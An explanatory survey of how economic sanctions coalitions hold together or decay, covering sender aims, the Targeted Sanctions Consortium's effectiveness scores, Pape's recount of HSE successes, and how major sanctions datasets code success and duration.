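# Theories of sanctions durability and coalition decay

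## Senders, targets and the meanings of durability

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, aid or travel that one or more governments impose on another country to change its government's behaviour. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, dates their first known use to 432 BCE, when Athens restricted trade with its neighbour Megara. After the First World War, the League of Nations adopted sanctions as one of its tools against aggression. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, counted about 600 sanctions programmes in place worldwide in 2023, up from about 200 ten years before.

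Some sanctions last a few months, but the United States embargo on Cuba, which began in 1960, was still in force more than sixty years later. Some coalitions keep applying the measures they agreed on, while others lose members before the target has suffered much. Political scientists and economists have been trying to explain these differences for about four decades, and they use "durability" to mean at least three things.

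### Definitions and instruments

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, define sanctions as actions a state takes to limit or end its economic relations with another state to try to make it change its policies. Under this definition, a steel tariff is a sanction if it comes with a political demand, but not if it only protects domestic steelmakers. The economist Gary Clyde Hufbauer defines sanctions as the deliberate "withdrawal, or threat of withdrawal, of customary trade or financial relations" by a government. "Customary" here means the level of trade that would probably have occurred without the sanctions, which nobody can observe directly. Hufbauer adds that students of international law often reserve the word for measures against states that have broken international obligations, but common usage is broader.

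A state or organisation that threatens or imposes sanctions is a sender, and the state it acts against is the target. When several states act together, one of them has usually started the effort. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, calls this state the primary sender and the states that cooperate with it secondary senders. Secondary sanctions, by contrast, are penalties on firms in third countries for dealing with the target. The United States was the primary sender in about 48 percent of the cases that Morgan and colleagues collected.

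Most sanctions efforts never become coalitions. Of 110 episodes that Drezner tabulated, 61 drew no cooperation with the primary sender and only ten drew significant cooperation. Findings about how coalitions decay are therefore based on relatively few cases.

An episode, meaning one sanctions dispute from start to finish, can begin before any trade stops. A threat links possible sanctions to behaviour the sender objects to. An official can make one in a speech, or a legislature can pass a conditional law. Imposition comes when the measures take effect. In the data of Morgan and colleagues, 567 of 1,412 cases, or 40 percent, never went beyond the threat. This matters for studies of how long sanctions last because, as Felbermayr and colleagues argue, a government that expects to give in under sanctions has good reason to give in to the threat, so imposed sanctions fall largely on governments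 that have already decided to hold out.

The main instruments are these:

- Trade bans stop imports from the target, exports to it, or both. A complete ban is usually called an embargo.
- Export controls forbid the sale of particular goods or technologies, such as weapons parts or advanced computer chips, or make the sale subject to a licence.
- Asset freezes stop named people, firms or governments from using money and property within the sender's reach.
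- Aid cuts suspend or end grants, loans and military assistance.
- Travel bans keep named people out of the sender's territory.

Senders often combine different types of sanctions, and they also use tariffs, blockades and exclusion from international payment systems. Complete trade bans have become very rare, covering fewer than one in a thousand country pairs since 2003, according to Felbermayr and colleagues. In 2023, about 7.5 percent of country pairs had a travel sanction in place, a similar share had a financial sanction, and about 2.5 percent had a trade sanction. The type of sanction probably affects how long it lasts. Felbermayr and colleagues report that senders are less likely to lift financial and travel sanctions, and suggest this may be because these sanctions cost them little.

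A government can rarely produce the economic effect by itself, whatever the instrument. Felbermayr and Morgan point out in *Understanding economic sanctions* that it has to write laws and regulations that govern what economic actors do. A sanction can therefore be fully in force legally while goods still cross the border.

### Duration, cohesion and pressure

Suppose eight states ban the sale of machine tools to a ninth. By the second year the target has found suppliers elsewhere and pays only slightly more than before. In the third year four senders drop the ban. The other four keep it in law until they repeal it in the tenth year.

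Duration, how long a sanction stays legally in force, was ten years. Coalition cohesion, the degree to which member states keep applying the sanctions, was complete for two years and then fell by half. Pressure, the economic harm the target still suffers at a given time, had mostly disappeared before any member left.

An observer who knew only about the four departures might blame them for the ban's failure, although the new suppliers had undone it before those members left. The failure could even have caused the departures. Drezner notes that domestic opponents of sanctions gain an argument when the target's behaviour does not change, so a ban that no longer hurts the target may give members a reason to leave.

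In the League of Nations' sanctions on Italy, both the cohesion among members and the pressure on Italy were weak. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League members restricted its access to credit and military goods but not to oil. Italy stockpiled, diverted its exports and pushed for self-sufficiency, and, as Iacoviello recounts, the member states eventually stopped enforcing the restrictions. The embargo on Cuba, by contrast, is among the longest on record, but for much of the Cold War Soviet support gave Cuba a substitute for the trade it had lost.

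Sanctions can also maintain pressure without full cooperation. When the United States and the European Union tightened sanctions on Iran in 2011 and 2012, they targeted payments to Iran's central bank instead of the ships that carried its oil. In Iacoviello's view, financial measures of this kind can close off a target's alternatives even when some countries continue to trade with it. Some of the harm may also outlast the sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues cite several studies in which trade, foreign investment and growth stayed depressed after senders lifted sanctions.

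The sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine show that pressure and cohesion can weaken separately. Felbermayr and colleagues quote an estimate that China and India, which had not joined the sanctions, took close to 75 percent of Russia's crude oil exports in the first quarter of 2023, compared with 26 percent in 2021. These purchases relieved the pressure on Russia without requiring any member to leave the coalition. By May 2026 the coalition was also less united. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's digest, reported that the United States was adding no new Russian names to its sanctions lists, did not support a lower price cap on Russian oil, and had temporarily lifted some oil restrictions after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in March. A count of coalition members would miss these changes because none of them is a formal exit.

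Legal texts provide the dates needed to measure duration. Measuring cohesion requires a yearly record of what every coalition member did, and measuring pressure requires an estimate of the trade that would have taken place without the sanctions. Duration is much easier to establish than the other two, so using it as a proxy for them calls for caution.

### How an episode ends

A sanction that ends after a year may have succeeded or failed, so its length means little unless one knows how it ended.

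Senders hope for target compliance, in which the sanctions end because the target gives the sender what it asked for. South Africa is the usual example. Its government began to make concessions in 1989, but Drezner notes that most senders kept their sanctions until it had dismantled every part of apartheid.

Both sides give something in a negotiated settlement, and they may reach one before any sanctions take effect. The Clinton administration spent more than a year trying to persuade the UN Security Council to sanction North Korea over its nuclear programme. It halted the effort in June 1994 and turned to talks. The two countries signed the Agreed Framework that October.

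Sender capitulation means that the sender lifts the sanctions without getting what it asked for. For example, President Reagan ended the grain embargo in 1981 that his predecessor had placed on the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan, even though Soviet troops were still in the country.

Other episodes lapse when an imposed measure reaches the end of its legal term without renewal, or when a threat drops out of the news. Morgan and colleagues close a threat case when they find no mention of sanctions for one year after the last report, so a threat last reported on 15 April 2001 ends in their data on 15 April 2002. Some rule of this kind is unavoidable, but this one adds a year to the recorded length of each abandoned threat.

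Finally, force can replace sanctions. The United States and its allies sanctioned Iraq after it seized Kuwait in 1990, and then went to war to drive it out. Force had replaced sanctions as the means of freeing Kuwait, but the UN sanctions stayed in place until 2003, twelve years after that war ended. The outcome codes that Morgan and colleagues use have no entry for force. They include one for stalemate, although that term describes a deadlock better than an ending.

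It can be hard to tell whether sanctions ended because the target complied or because the sender capitulated. A government that wants to drop a costly measure has good reason to announce that it worked, and Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution with official statements that end sanctions after many years, since the sender's aims may have changed. Some measures are unlikely to end through compliance. Iacoviello sees little expectation that the restrictions on China's access to advanced chip-making technology will be lifted in the foreseeable future, whatever China does.

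### The collective action problem

Primary senders look for partners because few states can do much harm alone. In Drezner's tabulation, a primary sender acting without help accounted for an average of 18 percent of the target's trade. Where cooperation was significant, the senders together accounted for 56 percent.

Each sender bears its own trade losses but shares the political benefit with other states. If sanctions stop a war or a weapons programme, every state that wanted this outcome gains, including those that gave up nothing.

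Invented figures make the incentives plain. Ten states all want a target to drop some policy. Each state that joins the sanctions adds 1 unit of political benefit for every one of the ten, itself included, and loses 3 units of trade. A state that stays out while the other nine hold firm earns 2 extra units, because the target is short of suppliers and pays more. One state's result then depends on the others as follows:

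| | The nine others all join | None of the others joins |
|---|---|---|
| This state joins | 7 | −2 |
| This state stays out | 11 | 0 |

A government does better by staying out in both columns. If all ten stay out for this reason, each ends with 0, although each could have had 7. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and Drezner finds the same structure in the enforcement of sanctions. The gain from defecting is also largest, at 4 units, when everyone else holds firm. A target will pay more to break a strong coalition. Soon after the American grain embargo began, Argentina joined the other large exporters in a pledge not to exploit it. A few days later, the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and Argentina stopped cooperating.

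The table simplifies a good deal by giving every member the same weight. Drezner cites work in trade theory which implies that, for goods with ready substitutes, a sender needs more than half of productive capacity before it can affect the target's terms of trade. An extra member therefore adds almost nothing to a coalition well below that threshold, while a member whose exit would take the coalition below it has a reason to stay that the table leaves out.

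Felbermayr and colleagues conclude that sanctions usually have small, short-lived economic effects on senders, but they also cite research in which the effects of the 2014 sanctions on Russia differed greatly among European Union members. An article on E-International Relations quotes a 1997 estimate that sanctions cost the United States $15–19 billion a year and led to the loss of up to 200,000 jobs. This was a small part of the American economy, but the losses fall on the firms that traded with the target, and their business often goes to competitors abroad, so political resistance can be stronger than the national total would suggest.

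Those firms can also defect on their own. The UN Security Council imposed general trade sanctions on Yugoslavia in May 1992, yet according to one report Drezner cites, more than a thousand loaded trucks passed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week. Sanctions busting is trade that gives the target what the sanctions deny it. Backsliding is a government's open decision to reduce or drop sanctions it had joined.

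Coalitions can form despite these poor incentives. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, observes that one state generally takes the lead and uses threats or side payments to bring in others, who would rather free ride on its efforts. Martin also notes that where no state was willing to lead, there may have been no sanctions, and datasets omit such cases. Researchers can therefore study only coalitions that have already overcome the free-rider problem once.

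States that agreed to limit AI development would face the same problem, since they would have to enforce the limits against others that could gain by ignoring them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China whose enforcement would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. An open letter in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026).

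## Coercing, constraining and signalling as separate aims

The age of a sanction means little unless one knows what the sender wanted. A sanction in its fifteenth year has failed so far if the sender wanted the target to release a prisoner, but it may be a success if the aim was to keep missile parts out of the target's factories.

The political scientist Francesco Giumelli argued in *Bringing Effectiveness into the Debate* (2010) that sanctions can coerce a target, constrain it or send a signal, and that each aim needs its own standard of success. His book *Coercing, Constraining, Signalling* (2011) applied this typology to UN and EU sanctions after the Cold War. Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho used the same three aims to score UN sanctions.

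One measure can serve several aims. A sender may freeze a financier's assets to make that person stop funding a terrorist group, and the freeze also leaves the group with less money for attacks.

### Success and age under each aim

A sender that coerces wants the target to change its behaviour. Once the target does what was demanded, the sender can lift the sanctions, so an old coercive sanction is one that has not yet worked. *How and when do sanctions work?* (Biersteker and van Bergeijk, 2015) reports that about 40 percent of successful attempts to change behaviour succeeded in the first year, while some 60 percent of the failures lasted more than three years. Part of this pattern arises because senders lift sanctions that have worked and often keep those that have not.

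A sender that uses sanctions to constrain a target wants to deny it the means to do something, even if the target never changes its mind. UN resolutions on al-Qaida since September 2001 contain no specific demands on the group's leaders. Biersteker (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, still rates these sanctions as an effective constraint, because al-Qaida almost completely lost the ability to move money across borders through banks.

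A constraint works only while it is in force, so the sender has a reason to keep it indefinitely, as with American controls on advanced chips. Long duration is consistent with a working constraint but does not prove that it works, because the target may have found other suppliers years ago. Testing this requires an estimate of what the target would have done without the sanctions. Giumelli suggests delay as an indicator, measured as how much later something happened than it would have without sanctions. By this standard, sanctions that stretch a weapons programme from five years to twelve have achieved something, even if the target still gets its weapon.

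Whether the UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s succeeded depends on its aim. As Drezner recounts in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (2011), the embargo cut Iraq's GDP roughly in half, yet Saddam Hussein kept obstructing the weapons inspectors, and most policy analysts called the sanctions a failure. But the embargo was quite effective at preventing Iraq from developing weapons of mass destruction.

A sender that uses sanctions to signal wants to express a norm to the target or to others watching. It succeeds if this audience understands what behaviour it condemns and treats the target as an offender. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that sanctions communicate norms more powerfully than diplomatic condemnation alone because the sender's own citizens bear some of the cost. The audience can include the sender's allies. The European Union's sanctions on Iran, for example, were partly a signal meant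 to keep allies from using military force.

Observers can learn very little about a signalling sanction from its age, because the sender has delivered most of the message by the day it imposes the measure. Lifting the measure also sends a message. Peez (2026) notes in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* that ending sanctions can symbolically readmit a former outcast, such as Syria, to international life. A government that does not want to send that message may keep a sanction long after it has stopped expecting any other benefit.

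Some theorists doubt that constraint is a separate aim. In *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) cannot imagine sanctions forcing the outcome of a dispute between states except by influencing the bargaining. On this view, denying a target money matters because it changes what the target will settle for. The argument is weaker for civil wars, where many UN sanctions fall on rebel groups, because denying a group resources can decide the conflict on the battlefield without any bargain. In Angola, according to Biersteker, the arms embargo and diamond sanctions deprived the rebel movement UNITA of resources it needed to continue and win the war.

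### The Targeted Sanctions Consortium

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and practitioners directed by Biersteker and Eckert, has produced the most detailed figures on how often each aim succeeds. Targeted sanctions fall on particular people, firms, armed groups or sectors of an economy, whereas comprehensive sanctions stop nearly all trade with a country. According to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, the consortium's database includes every targeted sanctions regime that the UN imposed between 1991 and 2014. The researchers divided these 23 country regimes into 63 case episodes.

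A case episode is one phase of a sanctions regime. A new one usually begins when the Security Council passes a resolution that changes the type of sanction, its target, its purpose or its enforcement. *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions* (Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert, 2016) uses this unit because a regime can change a great deal over the years, yet journalists and officials tend to judge "the sanctions against Iran" as a whole. The unit makes duration harder to study, because a regime lasting more than a decade appears in the data as several shorter spells.

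The researchers gave each case episode two scores for every aim it pursued. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's codebook (2019) sets out the scales. An outcome score runs from 1 to 5:

- For coercion, 1 means that the target ignored the resolution or did not significantly change its behaviour, 3 that it made significant concessions, and 5 that it met all the principal objectives.
- For constraint, 1 means no noticeable effect, 3 a slight rise in the target's costs, and 5 a significant rise in costs and a change of strategy.
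- For signalling, 1 means that the Council expressed no norm or that nobody stigmatised the target, and 5 that the norm was clear and the target fully stigmatised or isolated.

A contribution score from 0 to 5 rates how much the UN sanctions contributed to the outcome, compared with diplomacy, military force and countries' own sanctions. A 0 means they made matters worse, a 3 that they reinforced other measures, and a 5 that they were the most important single factor. If the contribution score is at least 3, the sanctions count as effective when the outcome score is 4 or 5 and as mixed when it is 3. In all other cases they count as ineffective. They would count as ineffective, for example, if a target met every demand because it had lost a war.

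Biersteker reports these results:

| Rating | Coercion | Constraint | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Mixed | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| Ineffective | 80% | 56% | 43% |

In the same paper's breakdown by objective, the figure for signalling is 25.4 percent. The two figures differ by only one of the 63 case episodes. UN sanctions did worst at coercion, which was the main purpose of nearly 60 percent of the resolutions.

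Biersteker and van Bergeijk conclude that sanctions are nearly three times as effective at constraining or signalling as at coercing. Some of the difference probably comes from the scoring scales. Sanctions score 4 for coercion only if the target meets most of the Council's objectives, but they score 4 for constraint if the target faces higher costs and makes minor changes of strategy. Sanctions can therefore count as effective constraints while the target carries on with the forbidden activity. The signalling score depends partly on how clearly the Council words its own resolution. Biersteker accepts that signalling is easier than coercing, and warns that this inflates the overall success rate of 22 percent.

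The contribution scores are also hard to check. The UN never used sanctions alone. Regional organisations had their own sanctions in place in 77 percent of cases, and 55 percent involved military force, so the researchers had to judge how much of each outcome to credit to the UN sanctions.

The success of sanctions also varied with the problem they addressed. They constrained their targets in two-thirds of the counter-terrorism episodes, but there were only about nine of these. In the seven episodes about the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, UN sanctions were ineffective for all three aims. Biersteker published these figures in January 2015, some months before Iran signed a nuclear agreement. By then Iran also faced American and European sanctions far broader than the UN's, so the agreement is weak evidence of what the UN measures could have achieved alone.

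### Sierra Leone, 1997–2010

The UN sanctions on Sierra Leone served all three aims at different times. After soldiers seized power in 1997, African governments condemned the coup, and the Security Council backed those governments and imposed sanctions. Biersteker judges that the Council's response sent the coup leaders a powerful signal.

By 2000 the UN Security Council was trying to restrain the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel group in Sierra Leone that profited from the diamond trade. The Council imposed sanctions on the country's diamond exports and later sanctioned neighbouring Liberia for supporting the rebels. The measures against Liberia almost completely stopped the illicit trade in rough diamonds between the two countries. This constrained the rebels because it reduced their income whatever they decided to do next.

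The rebels signed an unconditional ceasefire in November 2000 and reaffirmed it in May 2001. They also agreed to let UN peacekeepers into territory they held. Biersteker attributes these decisions partly to the sanctions, along with British troops and peace talks. Sanctions that reinforce other measures score 3 for contribution, the lowest score that counts as effective. Constraining the rebels probably also helped to coerce them, since a group running out of money has more reason to accept a ceasefire.

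In the fifth and last phase, from 2002 to 2010, the Council kept sanctions in place after the war while it pressed the new government to hold local elections and get a war crimes court working. In a study that measured only duration, the total of about thirteen years might count as a failure, although the rebels had signed the ceasefire in the fourth year.

### Drezner's criticism of targeted sanctions

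Governments turned to targeted sanctions largely because of the comprehensive sanctions on Iraq, where the price of a family's monthly food rose 250-fold in five years and much of the world blamed the United States and the UN. Drezner finds moderate support in the research for the claim that targeted sanctions are more humane. He finds no systematic evidence that they win more concessions than comprehensive ones, and in many ways they seem to do worse.

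Drezner cites research by Michael Brzoska which found that arms embargoes changed the target's behaviour less than 8 percent of the time, even though the senders grew more satisfied with them over the years. Another study found that when the United States tried to use access to capital markets against Sudan, Russia and China, all the targeted entities found other financing at minimal cost.

Drezner attributes the popularity of targeted sanctions to the sender's domestic and diplomatic needs. A targeted sanction shows that the government is "doing something", draws little criticism from humanitarian groups and barely disturbs trade, so it can stay in force indefinitely. A sanction can therefore last without coercing or constraining its target, because nobody in the sender country objects to it enough to repeal it.

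The consortium's 10 percent success rate for coercion supports Drezner's pessimism. It cannot show whether comprehensive sanctions would have done better, because the consortium left them out of its database. A count of concessions also does not show how well targeted sanctions work as a constraint. Sanctions did hold back a weapons programme in Iraq, but this is poor evidence for targeted sanctions because the embargo there covered nearly all trade.

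Giumelli sets a different test, under which sanctions have failed only if another course of action would have done better. This is a fair standard for a government choosing between imperfect options, but applying it requires guessing what the alternative would have achieved.

### Choosing the aim afterwards

Having three aims also makes it easier to excuse a failure. A government that could not change the target's behaviour can claim that it only meant to constrain the target or express disapproval. EUIdeas' *Sanctions and the rise of a geopolitical EU* (2021) comes close to this reasoning. It argues that Russia's keeping Crimea does not by itself mean the sanctions failed, since the territory's return was "most probably not what decision-makers had in mind". That may be true, but hardly any sanction can fail if its aim is inferred from what was realistic.

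The Targeted Sanctions Consortium took the aims of sanctions from documents written when each phase began. It counts a sanction as coercive if the resolution makes specific demands, such as to stop an activity or join peace talks. Later statements by a government cannot remove those demands from the text. UN sanctions also failed in 56 percent of attempts to constrain and 43 percent of attempts to signal.

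This answer is strongest for coercion. The researchers inferred the aim of constraining partly from which people and sectors the Council had sanctioned. When they assessed signalling, they considered how stigmatised the target felt, which nobody can know in advance. They also found that most UN sanctions pursued all three aims, so someone defending the sanctions usually has three chances to find a success. A stricter test would set the main aim, and define failure to achieve it, on the day the sanctions begin. That is harder with American sanctions because, as Peez observes, the United States often words its aims more ambiguously than the UN or the European Union.

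Critics of the sanctions imposed on Russia since 2022 point out that Russia is still fighting in Ukraine. Peez replies that the sanctions also aim to constrain, and that Russia's forces are arguably fighting less well than they could without them. Peez does not estimate the size of this effect, so the claim is plausible but unproven. Peez is more definite that the temporary American oil waivers of May 2026 weakened the sanctions both as a constraint and as a signal.

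## How the datasets code success, duration and participation

Most statistics on sanctions come from five datasets, apart from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's figures, which cover only UN sanctions. Each dataset has its own rules for what counts as one case, when it starts and ends, and whether it succeeded. Two studies can therefore give different estimates of how long sanctions usually last, even if there is no dispute about the facts of any particular embargo.

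### The five datasets

The oldest dataset, HSE, is named after Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The third edition of their *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) covers 174 case studies, beginning with the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War. It divides some cases that have several targets or in which the sender's goals changed, giving 204 observations. Cuba appears three times: twice for American attempts to destabilise its government, before and after it lost Soviet support, and once for attempts to stop its military activity abroad.

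Hufbauer and colleagues generally leave out export controls meant only to keep weapons and military equipment from a country. They include the Western controls on the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War because those also aimed to weaken whole economies. Findings from their dataset may therefore be a poor guide to narrow controls on a single technology.

Morgan and colleagues built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset partly to test whether threats work before anyone imposes sanctions. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of its 1,412 cases, and 672 of all the cases were purely trade disputes. The researchers searched news archives and newspaper indexes for possible cases and wrote a summary of each, which coders used to fill in the variables. The newest version on the TIES website ends in 2005.

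The largest collection is the Global Sanctions Data Base (GSDB). Its fifth release covers 1950 to 2025 and has 1,794 cases, up from 1,547 in the fourth. The compilers added 283 cases and removed 36, which they either dropped after review or merged into others. In *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) define a case broadly, by a distinct official document, such as an American executive order, or by media reports of sanctions. They warn that more cases do not mean a proportional rise in economic impact. One government can produce many cases by issuing many orders.

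Two smaller datasets focus on the most active senders. EUSANCT, which Weber and Schneider released in 2020, has 325 cases of sanctions threatened or imposed by the European Union, the United States, the UN or a coalition of them. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel 2023) introduced the IST dataset, which tracks how sanctions end. It covers 399 cases that were in place in 1990 or began later, and senders had lifted more than 73 percent of them by 2018.

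| | HSE | TIES | GSDB | EUSANCT | IST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1914–2000 | 1945–2005 | 1950–2025 | 1989–2015 | 1990–2018 |
| Cases | 174 (204 observations) | 1,412 | 1,794 | 325 | 399 |
| Threats count? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Main sources | Earlier scholarship, official statements, press | News archives and indexes | Official documents, press, other datasets | News archive, other datasets | Official documents |
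| Success rule | Result × contribution, 9 or more out of 16 | Outcome codes; the user chooses which count as success | A separate outcome for each objective | Outcome for each sender, plus the HSE measure | No success score among the main variables |
| Start | First threat or measure | First threat or measure, or breach of a standing law | Imposition | Separate date for each sender | Imposition |
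| End | Significant policy change by either side, or the campaign withers away | Compliance, lifting, a decision to drop the threat, or a year of silence after a threat | Termination, by month where known | Separate date for each sender | Lifting, including gradual steps |
| Participation | Cooperation score from 1 to 4; support from an international organisation | Up to five senders; primary sender; institution involved | Unilateral or multilateral; version by country pair | EU, US and UN coded separately | EU, UN, US or regional sender |

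Datasets differ in which acts they count as sanctions. When the World Trade Organization rules in a state's favor and permits it to restrict trade with the offender, TIES counts those restrictions as a sanction. The GSDB excludes them, as Felbermayr and colleagues explain, and also excludes ordinary tariffs.

Attia and Grauvogel present official documents as an improvement on the media reports used in earlier datasets. This contrast applies best to TIES, since the GSDB also draws on UN resolutions and government orders. Official documents are less useful for coding threats that never become law, and they may not record when a government quietly stops enforcing a ban.

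### How Hufbauer and colleagues score success

Hufbauer and colleagues give each episode two scores from 1 to 4 and multiply them. The policy result measures how far the sender achieved its goals, from 1 for failure to 4 for goals largely or entirely met. The sanctions' contribution is scored 1 if they made matters worse, 2 if they did little or nothing, 3 if they contributed substantially and 4 if they were decisive. An episode counts as a success if the product is 9 or more.

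In South Africa, for example, apartheid ended, so the policy result is scored 4. Hufbauer and colleagues judge that sanctions contributed substantially, so the contribution is scored 3. The product is 12, which counts as a success. In Haiti, the military ruler Raoul Cédras lost power, so the policy result is also 4. But the sanctions had driven Haitians to flee towards the United States, so their contribution is scored 1 and the product is only 4.

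Neither score can exceed 4, so a 2 on either one limits the product to 8, and reaching 9 requires at least 3 on both. Requiring both scores to be 3 or more would therefore identify the same episodes as successes without any multiplication. The product matters only to researchers who use the full scale from 1 to 16.

Hufbauer and colleagues accept that the scores require a good deal of judgment, and they rely heavily on earlier scholars' conclusions about each episode. Their standard for success is fairly modest. Sanctions can count as successful even if they did not determine the outcome and the sender achieved only part of what it wanted.

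### Pape's recount

The political scientist Robert Pape thought that this standard classified results achieved by military force as sanctions successes. The second edition of the HSE study, published in 1990, had counted 40 successes in 115 cases, or 34 percent. Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* and accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, the concession came after the sanctions or the threat of them, and there was no more credible explanation for it.

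| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Argentina, 1982: British troops retook the Falkland Islands |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 | Egypt, 1956: it refused international control of the Suez Canal |
| The dispute was commercial | 6 | Chile, 1965: the quarrel was over the price of copper |
| The evidence was indeterminate | 3 | Lesotho, 1982: South Africa used both commando raids and economic pressure |
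| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | Nepal, 1989: it agreed not to buy weapons from China |

Three of the five successes concerned issues Pape calls trivial. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners, El Salvador agreed to keep three convicted murderers in prison, and Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. Another was South Korea's decision to give up a nuclear reprocessing plant. Pape also removed 30 entries from the dataset, mostly because they were trade disputes, strategic embargoes or economic warfare. That left 5 successes in 85 cases, or 6 percent.

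Some of these corrections are hard to dispute if Pape has the facts right. Hufbauer and colleagues counted the League of Nations' pressure on Greece in 1925 as a sanctions success, but according to Pape, the League's Council rejected sanctions and chose a naval demonstration instead.

Other corrections depend on how one divides the credit between sanctions and force. White rule in Rhodesia ended in 1979 after fourteen years of sanctions and a growing guerrilla war, and Pape attributes the outcome to the war. Under Pape's rules, force gets the credit if a target concedes long after sanctions began but soon after a military threat, unless the target's own leaders credibly said otherwise. This probably undercounts sanctions that wore a target down over many years. Pape also checked the successes claimed by Hufbauer and colleagues but did not look for missed successes among the recorded failures,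 so the recount could hardly have produced a higher number.

Elliott replied in *International Security*, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The third edition of the HSE study, which Elliott co-wrote, keeps the standard that Pape had attacked, under which sanctions must contribute substantially to a success but other pressures may contribute too. Much of the disagreement comes from this choice of standard. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions can achieve political goals independently of force, so his lower figure is more relevant to a government hoping to avoid a war. A government that expects to combine sanctions with military pressure would learn more from the HSE scores, although these cannot show what the sanctions would have achieved alone.

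The dispute also affects research on duration. If 18 of the 40 successes were endings by force, a study that treats all 40 as target compliance mixes two processes. Pape reports that the 18 episodes lasted 30 months on average, while the eight clear successes and indeterminate cases averaged 14 months. The pooled average is about 25 months. Pape infers that sanctions work quickly if they work at all, and that senders often turn to force when they see sanctions failing. Eight cases are very few to support this, but the calculation shows how much the estimated time to success can depend on whether successes are attributed to sanctions or to force.

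### Recoding between editions

Peter van Bergeijk and Muhammad Siddiquee drew attention in 2017 to changes in method between the second and third editions of the HSE study. The scale for the sanctions' contribution shows why such changes matter:

| Score | Second edition, as Pape quotes it | Third edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negative | Negative |
| 2 | Minor | Little or none |
| 3 | Modest | Substantial |
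| 4 | Significant | Decisive |

A sanction that had no effect scored 1 under the old wording and scores 2 under the new one. If the sender got everything it wanted anyway, the product rises from 4 to 8. Both figures are below the success threshold of 9, so this change alone creates no new successes. It would still affect any study that uses the full scale, because some episodes' scores double without any new evidence.

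At the upper end of the scale, the labels may have changed more than the scores. The second edition gives the withdrawal of Dutch aid from Suriname in the 1980s as an example of a "modest" contribution, and the third gives it as an example of a "substantial" one, but it scores 3 in both. Still, a coder using the new labels might hesitate to call a modest contribution "substantial", and so score a new episode lower than a coder using the old labels would. Researchers who compare findings from the two editions need to check whether a difference comes from the added cases, the revised scale or a real change in how sanctions work.

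### Success in the other datasets

Morgan and colleagues record how each case in TIES ended instead of applying a single definition of success. The success rate therefore depends on which outcomes count as success and which cases are included. If success means that the target gave in partly or fully, sanctions succeeded in 27 percent of all cases. Adding negotiated settlements raises the figure to 41 percent. Also excluding cases that were still running or had an unknown outcome raises it to 56 percent.

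TIES coders also rated how good the settlement was for each side on a scale from 0 to 10. They often disagreed about the numbers but nearly always agreed about which side had done better. Morgan and colleagues therefore advise against using either side's rating alone.

The GSDB records a separate outcome for each of the sender's stated objectives, so a sanction meant both to end a war and to promote democracy can count as a partial success on one and a failure on the other. The compilers take these outcomes from official statements or from indirect confirmation in the news. Syropoulos, Felbermayr and colleagues (2022), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, call these assessments highly subjective and possibly biased, because policymakers may disguise their real aims. EUSANCT records an outcome for each sender and also adopts the HSE measure of effectiveness, so it probably inherits the problem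 Pape raised about dividing credit.

### Why the average length differs

Morgan and colleagues give an average length of 2.43 years for TIES cases with a known end and 6.4 years for HSE episodes. The choice of cases could produce the whole gap, so the gap is not proof that either group of researchers misdated its sanctions.

Suppose that 70 minor sanctions disputes lasted one year each and 30 prominent ones lasted six years each. The average duration would be 2.5 years in a dataset that includes all 100 disputes and 6 years in one that includes only the prominent ones, even though both datasets have the right dates for every case they contain.

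Morgan and colleagues think TIES differs from HSE probably because TIES includes threats, economic disputes and less prominent cases. They hired assistants who could read sources in many languages and spent much time looking for little-known disputes. Hufbauer and colleagues say they probably missed many sanctions between smaller powers, which are often poorly documented in English. The United States is a sender in about 60 percent of HSE cases and the primary sender in 48 percent of TIES cases.

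The invented figures show only that selection could explain the whole gap. A direct test would compare the lengths of the same episodes in both datasets, or drop the threats and trade disputes from TIES and recalculate the average. Until someone does this, 2.43 years is a poor forecast of how long sanctions will last once a coalition has imposed them over a security dispute.

Coding rules also affect the averages. Hufbauer and colleagues subtract the starting year from the final year and count every episode as at least one year. They would therefore record two years both for an episode from January 1981 to November 1983, which lasted 34 months, and for one from December 1981 to January 1983, which lasted about 13 months. These errors partly cancel out, but the one-year minimum lengthens every brief episode.

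TIES records exact dates, except that it adds a year of silence to abandoned threats. It also splits some disputes that an observer might treat as one. If a sender sanctions a country over human rights and later threatens further sanctions over terrorism, TIES records two cases.

In both datasets, an episode can begin with a threat, before any measure is in force. An HSE episode can also end when the campaign "simply withers away", even if no one has repealed the law. Neither dataset's average duration therefore strictly measures how long sanctions were legally in force. The latest version of TIES does give the date sanctions took effect, so researchers can exclude the threat period.

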